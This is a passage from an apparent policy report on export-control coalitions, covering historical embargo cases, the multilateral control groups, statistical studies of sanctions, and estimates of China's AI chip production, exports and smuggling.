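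Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, after less than 11 months. No ally had left CoCom, but the United States had abandoned its own restraint. The case is most relevant to chipmaking tools that several allies can make, because Alsthom already had a licence to make the rotors. It is less relevant to ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company can currently replace.

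### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, unlike in the pipeline dispute, the governments agreed on what to withhold, but companies deceived them. CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet Union of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently, because such tools can cut complex shapes very precisely. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines that could shape ship propellers 30 feet across, for 17.4 million dollars. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled the machines.

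According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told its government that the tools were a simpler model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told its government that its computers were for less advanced machinery. In 1983 Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines.

By December 1983, the Soviet Union had two of the nine-axis machines in place, which CoCom had meant to withhold. Japanese officials said the first warning came two years later, when the Moscow manager of a trading company involved in the deal demanded money for his silence and then wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from a series of clues. In either case, the Soviet Union had plenty of time to use the machines.

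The harm is harder to establish. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to track the quieter submarines. King's College London reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest is nearly 60 times the price of the four larger machines, so a seller's profit can be far smaller than what the sale costs its country's allies.

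These estimates depend on what the Soviet Union could have bought elsewhere. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the purpose (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba*). Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold it 140 sophisticated milling machines over ten years, with computer controls from Kongsberg (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). If those machines could do similar work, Toshiba's sale added less to Soviet capability than the Pentagon claimed, but companies had been breaching the embargo for much longer.

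The members tightened their controls after the scandal. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a stronger export law. A Japanese court could convict Toshiba Machine only over later shipments of parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

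The United States also put pressure on neutral countries. The Insider reports that about a hundred companies in Austria alone were diverting components to the East in the early 1980s. Austria tightened its controls, but some loopholes remained.

### The foreign availability test

American companies complained that some controls only handed sales to foreigners. In 1977 Congress told the president to stop controlling goods that the Soviet bloc could freely obtain elsewhere, unless national security required the control. The Commerce Department had to establish four things before it found such "foreign availability":

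- The controlled country could actually obtain the product.
- The product came from outside American jurisdiction.
- Its quality was comparable to that of the American product.
- There was enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

If the president overrode a positive finding, he had to negotiate with the governments whose companies supplied the product. If he couldn't persuade them to stop the supply within six months, which he could extend to 18, the licence requirement ended. This gave the government a deadline for dealing with outside suppliers, much like a scheduled review in which the restraint lapses by default.

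The test loosened few controls at first. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the congressional audit office, found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Congress had expected each to take 90 days, but the nine took 16 months on average. Commerce had trouble getting evidence about foreign products and was reluctant to publish a finding if the Defense Department disagreed. Only two of the nine assessments led Commerce to lift a control.

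One of these concerned automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers into chips. Commerce found in July 1986 that foreign saws were available and ended the licence requirement for sales within the West. Getting CoCom's agreement and freeing sales to the Soviet bloc took another eight months. Commerce reached the opposite conclusion about step-and-repeat mask aligners, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. The test could therefore distinguish a chipmaking tool that outsiders sold from a more demanding one that they did not.

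Personal computers took longer. The Commerce Department was already investigating the world supply of foreign 16-bit machines in August 1987, according to *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987). It did not announce that it would ease the controls until July 1989. By then, according to Physics Today, the Soviet bloc was getting computers made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, none of which belonged to CoCom. Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* explained that the new rules allowed exports of machines ten times as powerful as before but still restricted the best models, such as those with Intel's 80386 processor.

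Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, objected that even the permitted computers would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess" (Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989)). He and the Commerce Department disagreed partly about quality. A Taiwanese computer might be good enough for an office but worse than an American one for designing weapons.

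In June 1990, CoCom's members agreed to lift many more restrictions, according to the Heritage Foundation. Outside supply can't explain all of this, because the Berlin Wall had fallen and the members feared the Soviet bloc less. In the early 1990s, the Commerce Department's foreign availability office announced a rise in the American licensing threshold for computers from 12.5 million to 67 million theoretical operations a second. This measure was similar in purpose to total processing performance. Tech Monitor reported that American law required the United States to act alone if CoCom did not agree within four months.

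The foreign availability test was still in the American regulations in June 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. China is now among the controlled countries, and the text still provides for consultation with "the former COCOM regime". But the test applies only to goods controlled for national security reasons, and the United States issued its 2022 controls on AI accelerators mainly on the separate ground of regional stability. Chipmakers therefore probably cannot use the test to challenge those controls.

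The test also measures something different from the leakage rate. For a controlled country, a "sufficient quantity" is enough to meet its military needs. Suppose the United States withholds 100,000 accelerators from such a country, outsiders replace 20,000, and the country's military needs 5,000. Outsiders have supplied more than the military needs, although the leakage rate is only 20%. The control no longer keeps chips from the military, but it still keeps 80,000 accelerators from the country's AI companies.

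### Four groups and the no-undercut rule

Wassenaar was founded in 1996, after CoCom closed, and is one of four export-control groups that still operate. All four are informal and decide by consensus. Russia belongs to three and China to one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Group | Founded | Goods | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear equipment, materials and technology | Member | Member |
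| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Applied, not admitted |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Member | Applied, not admitted |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Member | Applied, not admitted |

Members of these groups tell each other which sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go from one to the next. If Germany refuses a company's application to export a reactor pump, for example, it notifies the other members. If the buyer then orders the same pump in Japan, the Japanese government follows a no-undercut rule and consults Germany before it decides. Wassenaar has a weaker version, in which a member may approve the sale without consulting but, for sensitive goods, should inform the others within 60 days.

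A no-undercut rule gives each member some assurance that a sale it refuses will not simply go to a competitor in another member state. The rule does nothing to stop an outsider, which has made no promise and doesn't receive the members' notices of refusal, and it may even help that outsider. If three members can make a particular pump and all three refuse to sell it, a fourth producer outside the group has the buyer to itself and can raise its price. Members could send the outsider their notices in the hope that it would cooperate, but this would also give it a list of customers.

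A no-undercut rule maintains restraint among members, but they lose the sale. Under the export-credit Arrangement, a member may instead match an outsider's offer, keeping the sale but giving up the restraint.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that, apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, they would sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that allow international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Pakistan does not allow this. Canada had built Pakistan's first power reactor, which opened in Karachi in 1972, but cut off fuel and parts in 1976. Pakistan then spent many years looking for another supplier.

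China, which was outside the group, agreed in 1991 to build a reactor of about 300 megawatts at Chashma. The reactor began supplying electricity in 2000, 28 years after the Karachi plant opened. Western reluctance to sell explains part of this gap, but Pakistan was also short of money. Chashma's first reactor had about a third of the capacity of the 900-megawatt reactor that France offered in 1990 but never delivered.

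China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, shortly after agreeing to build a second reactor at Chashma, Pakistan. The other members accepted that deal as an earlier commitment. China later agreed to build a third and a fourth, and argued that its old agreement with Pakistan covered those too. The United States disagreed, but the group had no penalty to impose, and the two reactors opened in 2016 and 2017. China then built two large, modern reactors near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each, which opened in 2021 and 2022.

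Liao concluded from the early coal talks that a club works badly without China. China's reactor sales to Pakistan suggest that its membership may not be enough either, if it can exempt the sales it cares about most. Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group committed China to common guidelines, and inspectors have access to the reactors it built in Pakistan, but the group did not stop the trade it had forbidden.

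No major supplier left the group over these sales. In 2008 the members made a large exception of their own by allowing nuclear trade with India at the request of the United States. Washington wanted closer relations with India and business for its companies, so the exception is poor evidence that outside competition forced the group to relax. But it weakened the American case against China, because both governments had put a partner ahead of the general rule.

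### Chinese drones and the missile rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with seven members, all of them Western allies. Its strictest rule covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should refuse to export these except in rare cases.

The founders of the missile-control group knew little about how outsiders would behave. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a review of the first American missile controls, found that the Commerce Department had concentrated on the participating countries as the major suppliers. The department had left out other countries that had sophisticated missile capabilities and might undermine the controls.

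The rule's effect on drones became important in the 2010s. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, fell under the strictest category, and the United States sold it to only a few close allies. It refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments. China sold its CH-4 and Wing Loong models to Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates instead. The American refusal delayed these buyers by a few years at most.

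The Chinese drones were cheaper than the Reaper but often less reliable. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit to fly, and Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale. The Emirates had more success with the Wing Loong II, which they used in strikes in Libya. A buyer that wanted to attack lightly defended targets could evidently manage with a Chinese drone, even if it would have preferred a Reaper.

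The United States then loosened its policy. In 2018 the Trump administration made drone exports easier, citing competition from Chinese copies of American designs. In 2020 it began treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted category, which let it consider sales of the Reaper more freely. The United States did this alone because the group had not agreed to change the rule. In 2025 it went further by reviewing large drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft.

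Chinese competition was only one of the pressures on Washington. American manufacturers had wanted these sales for years, and Israel and Turkey were selling drones too. Turkey belongs to the regime, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries too small a payload to fall under the strictest rule. Still, this is the clearest case among the three groups of a leading member relaxing its own restraint after an outsider took its customers. The group survived because a member could reinterpret the rule without leaving.

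### The groups in 2026

SIPRI reports that Russia has used its vote to block new items on the control lists of all three groups it belongs to. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* estimates that adding an item to Wassenaar's lists can take up to three years even without a veto. By then a chip threshold might be two generations out of date. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state, so the group could not adopt the American chip policy towards China even if Russia agreed.

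Wassenaar's members have partly worked around the blocking of new controls. They have continued to discuss controls on semiconductors and quantum computers, and European governments have since put some of the blocked proposals into their own law. CSIS calls the informal effort to align national controls without Russia "Wassenaar minus one".

The larger change is in the United States, which SIPRI describes as a leading member of all four groups "until recently". The Biden administration went beyond the agreed lists in its controls on China but supported the groups' work. The Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. Allies have less reason to refuse sales if the United States may later lift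 the same restriction in exchange for a concession from China.

Since 2023 China has also restricted exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them, partly in response to American controls. A government that joins in restricting chip exports now has to consider the supplies it might lose as well as the sales. China also says that it values the multilateral groups, and SIPRI suggests that their members review China's old applications to join.

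### Statistical studies of sanctions

Political scientists have looked for patterns across many more cases, but they study economic sanctions in general. Their findings are indirect evidence about AI chip controls, because governments usually impose sanctions to make a target change its behaviour, while a chip control can achieve its aim just by keeping the chips away.

Lisa Martin, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), analysed 99 sanctions cases to see what made other states join in. She found that they cooperated more when the leading state accepted a visible cost itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. The pipeline dispute fits her finding about cost, because Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, months before expecting the Europeans to give up their pipeline orders.

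Earlier studies had found that sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded less often. Daniel Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested whether this was because large coalitions negotiate badly with the target or because their members break their promises. His statistical results supported the second explanation. Coalitions without the backing of an international organisation tended to weaken as members backslid, and the leading state could do better by acting alone.

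Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) questioned the original pattern in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, using a newer collection of 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 that included both imposed sanctions and threats that governments never carried out. Multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones in these data, so the answer depends heavily on which cases researchers collect.

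Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) comes closest to measuring backfill. Early studied American sanctions since 1950 and identified "sanctions busters", third countries whose trade with the target grew substantially while the sanctions were in force. Sanctions were less likely to succeed when the target had such trading partners. Many of these countries were American allies, which had strong commercial ties and less reason to fear punishment from Washington. Dubai's trade with Iran is one of his main examples.

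Early's measure is still a poor estimate of the leakage rate. It covers a target's total trade, so it could rise because a third country sold the target more food, even if the target still could not buy a particular machine. Trade might also have grown without the sanctions.

All these studies also face a selection problem, because governments do not choose at random when to form a coalition. Suppose that sanctions by one country work in 60% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and that a coalition raises each figure by ten points. Governments act alone in 80 easy and 20 hard cases, and form coalitions in 10 easy and 90 hard ones. Governments acting alone then succeed in 52 cases out of 100, and coalitions in only 34, even though a coalition improves the chance of success in both easy and hard cases. Outsiders are also more likely to step in where the target can pay well, which may be where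 sanctions would have failed without them. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the target's wealth, but not for everything a government knew when it made its choice.

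## China's capacity to make and export AI chips

China is the main producer of AI accelerators outside the group. Its largest chip designer, Huawei, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, and nearly all of it will stay in China.

### Estimates of output

Huawei announces its plans for new chips but not how many it makes. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch AI built up the 2026 figure from the chips that each source of memory could supply:

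| Model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates of the smuggled quantities are highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. But the total matches the shipments Huawei expected, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*.

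To add up different models, analysts convert them to H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 performs 1 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and an H100 about 1.98 quadrillion, so a 950 counts as 0.505. The older 910C, which is faster on paper, counts as about 0.79. Huawei's output in 2026 is then

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100 equivalents.

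Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100 equivalents. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei makes only 6% as much as Nvidia. The gap with the whole American industry is wider. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

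Earlier forecasts varied a great deal. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected output to collapse in 2026. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025, assumed steady growth and gave a median and a high case. The figures in brackets are millions of H100 equivalents, counting the still older 910B as half a 910C:

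| Estimate for Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 (0.6) | Up to 300,000 (0.2) | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 (0.3) | 1 million (0.6) | 2 million (1.0) |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 (0.6) | 2 million (1.3) | 4 million (2.0) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 (0.6) | 1.5 million (0.9) | – |

McGuire also reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Analysts disagree about that year partly because TSMC made many of the dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside the chips. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, so estimates that count only dies made in Chinese fabs are much lower. Some reports also count dies instead of finished chips. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, and the company's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would make only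 800,000 two-die chips.

Patel and colleagues forecast up to 300,000 chips for 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. The two estimates agree on what Chinese HBM could support, but Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would have no other memory. Epoch AI also counts chips with slower memory, leftover foreign stock and smuggled parts.

ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* attributes the highest figure, 5 million Chinese chips in 2026, to an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank. The figure covers the whole Chinese industry, including Cambricon, which planned to triple its output that year. It doesn't measure how powerful the chips are.

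Market researchers often measure money or market share. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, in The Korea Times, reports that TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. But the Chinese government has capped purchases of Nvidia's H200, so local suppliers could gain share without making more chips.

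Based on Epoch AI's inputs, Chinese HBM could support roughly 400,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, up from about 120,000 in 2026, because the number of wafers feeding chip production should more than triple. If Huawei also made another 750,000 chips with slower memory, the total would be about 800,000 H100 equivalents, slightly less than in 2026. Better yields, faster chips or more smuggling would raise that figure. McGuire's median case of 1 million for 2027 is therefore plausible, but his high case would need much more memory than China seems likely to make.

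### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The table combines figures from Epoch AI and the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Speed is in quadrillions of operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Companies use 4-bit numbers mainly to run trained models. Bandwidth is how fast the memory can send data to the processor.

| Chip | Release | Speed | Memory | Bandwidth |
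|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 13.5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 288 GB | 19–22 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-to-late 2027 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's request, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory, which suits the stage when the model generates its answer. Using a different chip for each stage lets Huawei save scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the jobs that need it most.

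McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's at some point in 2027, assuming that Huawei would not release the 960 until the end of that year. In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and promised the 960PR for the third. If Huawei keeps to those dates, Nvidia's Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT and four times as fast as the 960PR on 4-bit numbers. It will be about nine times as fast as either on 8-bit numbers, which are more useful for training.

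Huawei's 960DT should roughly match the peak speed of Nvidia's H200, which came out in late 2023, so Huawei is still more than three years behind. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 as twice as fast as the 960DT, apparently because it uses the H200's peak speed when skipping zeros.

Peak figures also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 79% that peak figures suggest. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get the run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

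Huawei compensates by linking 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But the CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The extra power use is less of a problem in China, which has plenty of electricity, than it would be for many foreign buyers.

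### Chips without the newest lithography

The Netherlands has barred sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so it cannot print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC prints each of the most critical layers in two to four passes, each slightly offset from the last.

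Extra passes take machine time and add defects. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that SMIC's next process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the dies may work. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about this size until 2030.

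Defects also explain why Huawei made the 950 weaker than the 910C. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect, so Huawei gave up speed for a process that can produce more chips. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of SMIC's small phone dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's smaller dies would work.

Later gains will have to come mostly from putting more silicon in each package. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but will not use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

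China has enough DUV machines. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, 70% of those it sold that year. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that these alone could process several million advanced wafers. That is a theoretical ceiling, since Chinese fabs also use the machines for ordinary chips and need other equipment. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year, and calculated that a third of that annual capacity would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

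Tom's Hardware blames Huawei's chip shortage on SMIC's slow expansion, whereas Epoch AI's forecasts assume that SMIC can make a die for every set of memory. If Tom's Hardware is right, those forecasts are too high. The ASML machines that China already owns also need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff, so China still depends on the Dutch company to keep them running.

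### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies stacked 8, 12 or more high. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. China accumulated 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which need eight each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

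The main domestic supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, a memory maker in Hefei. Wang, Xie and Patel estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. About 35% of CXMT's memory dies pass the first stage and 70% of those survive stacking, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable.

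CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide, earns higher margins than CXMT's HBM and gives more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT's prospectus for its share offering doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the company to shift production to HBM because they think the Chinese government, which has a large indirect stake in CXMT, will press it to do so.

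*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic. It describes CXMT as one generation behind the Korean leaders and already shipping HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026. Wang and colleagues think CXMT still struggles to make the previous type reliably. Huawei's heavy use of slower memory in 2026 fits their account better.

### Sales abroad

At Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company does "not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei had recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing scarce components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

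But Xu also said that Huawei sells small quantities in a few countries with especially high demand, which he did not name. At the same conference, his colleague Wang Tao promised to "offer the world a new option". The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* describes Huawei as leading a government-backed campaign to export Chinese technology and exploring markets that include Malaysia and Egypt. The 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), but an earlier launch does not increase Huawei's supply of memory.

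A government can send a few chips abroad for diplomatic reasons even while its own companies go short. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would get the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000. But it is less than 0.4% of what Nvidia makes in a year. China could therefore already equip a favoured government that a club had cut off, but it could not offset a general limit on compute.

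### What China could supply in 2028

Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If a club withheld 10 million H100 equivalents from foreign buyers that year, Huawei could replace at most a tenth of them, and only by exporting every chip it made with Chinese HBM. In the leakage formula, an outsider this small replaces little even if its supply responds strongly to price.

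The brokerage Bernstein expects much more. According to a defence forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Bernstein forecasts that Chinese AI chip supply will rise from 16 billion dollars in 2025 to 19 billion in 2026, 39 billion in 2027 and 91 billion in 2028, when supply would slightly exceed Chinese demand of 88 billion. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* takes this as a sign that China will turn to exports.

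The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Even at 40,000 dollars each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, 91 billion dollars would buy about 2.3 million chips. If other Chinese designers used their share of domestic HBM as efficiently as Huawei does, the whole industry would make about 1.4 million H100 equivalents from that memory. Bernstein's figure therefore implies higher prices, much better yields, or many more chips with slower or foreign memory. An earlier Bernstein report, *中国AI芯片大报告*, suggested that the shortage could end by 2027, a year earlier than the firm now forecasts.

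Even by Bernstein's figures, China would have little to export. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to sell $82 billion worth of chips at home in 2028, which would leave $9 billion worth for export, or 225,000 to 450,000 chips at $20,000 to $40,000 each.

The lower forecast could prove too low if Huawei keeps using slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would do so after the 950PR, but the 960PR announced in September has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that it might. If it does, Huawei could make many more chips for running models than its HBM supply allows, though they would be less useful for training.

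In an optimistic scenario for 2030, where Chinese companies devote 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but enough to supply several large foreign customers. A club that began restraining compute in 2027 and reviewed the policy every two years might face little competition at its first review but a serious exporter soon after.

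### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Nvidia, ASML and the Chinese government have argued that export controls speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. A company that cannot buy foreign chips has to buy local ones, which gives local suppliers money and experience. Supporters of controls reply that China had already decided to become self-sufficient, and that its progress came from foreign equipment that the controls failed to block.

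China clearly aimed to build its own chip industry before the United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022. Hefei's investment funds paid for about 80% of the first phase of CXMT's project in 2016 and kept backing it through nearly a decade of losses. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, so it must have started work on them before the controls.

Export controls can push a government to pursue an old goal faster. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but bought $7.3 billion worth in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the clearest case of a control encouraging a substitute. CXMT had little reason to make HBM while Samsung would sell it to China, and even now CXMT would earn more from ordinary memory.

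People often conflate export controls that have opposite effects on Huawei. Controls on Nvidia's chips protect Huawei from its strongest competitor, while controls on lithography and memory limit how many chips it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 with unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and up to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Chinese customers might not have wanted 5 million if they could have bought Nvidia's chips instead, but the memory controls almost certainly reduced Huawei's output.

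Losing access to TSMC seems to have had a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold with the 910C. But a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. When Huawei had to rely more on SMIC, it produced the 950, which is slower than the 910C.

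The evidence on foreign equipment supports the other half of the case for controls. The Netherlands did not extend its export rules to more of the advanced DUV machines until September 2024, so Chinese companies had about two years after the American controls to stockpile them. But the threat of controls caused some of that buying. Stockpiled machines help a country make chips for a few years, but they don't necessarily help it replace the foreign supplier.

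A fair test would compare products that are similarly hard to make, some under export controls and some not. If controls speed up substitutes, Chinese suppliers should advance faster in the controlled products. Hybrid bonders, which join stacked dies and are mostly uncontrolled, offer a little evidence. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026. China was therefore developing a substitute while it could still buy the foreign product, though Naura may have expected controls later. EUV machines have been strictly controlled since 2019, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese version until after 2030, but they are so hard to make that they may be weak evidence about easier products.

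In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. If Chinese companies and officials had favoured local chips only because they could not get better ones, they should have bought as many H200s as they could. Instead the government resisted the sales, then let a few companies buy limited numbers. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but China's continued limit on purchases makes a lasting preference for local suppliers more likely. The limit cannot show whether that preference predates the controls or grew out of them, because a buyer that has lost its supplier once has good reason to expect it to happen again.

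On this evidence, controls on finished chips have probably sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory have slowed those suppliers more than the extra demand has helped them. A firmer answer would need product-by-product data on what Chinese companies planned and spent before 2022.

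## Chips re-exported or rented out through third countries

Huawei will make the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026. Chinese companies probably rent more computing power than that in data centres outside China, on American chips that they could not lawfully buy. The backfill here is the club's own chips, so a state that doesn't apply the club's rule can supply them without a fab, by hosting them or allowing their re-export.

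Re-exporting or renting out chips through third countries changes what the restraint costs its members. Nvidia loses a sale when a Chinese company replaces a withheld Nvidia chip with a Huawei chip, but keeps the sale if a Malaysian data centre buys the Nvidia chip and rents it to the same company. Nvidia therefore has no commercial reason to want such rentals stopped. Under a general limit on the world's compute, the rental would not be leakage, since regulators could count each chip at the factory, wherever it went afterwards.

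### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Chip smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale to a permitted buyer, after which the chips are sent on to China. Public evidence of this trade comes mostly from criminal cases and journalism. Epoch AI cites an indictment that accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 62,500 chips. Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled by repeatedly drawing at random from plausible values for such cases. Any such total also depends on a guess about undiscovered shipments.

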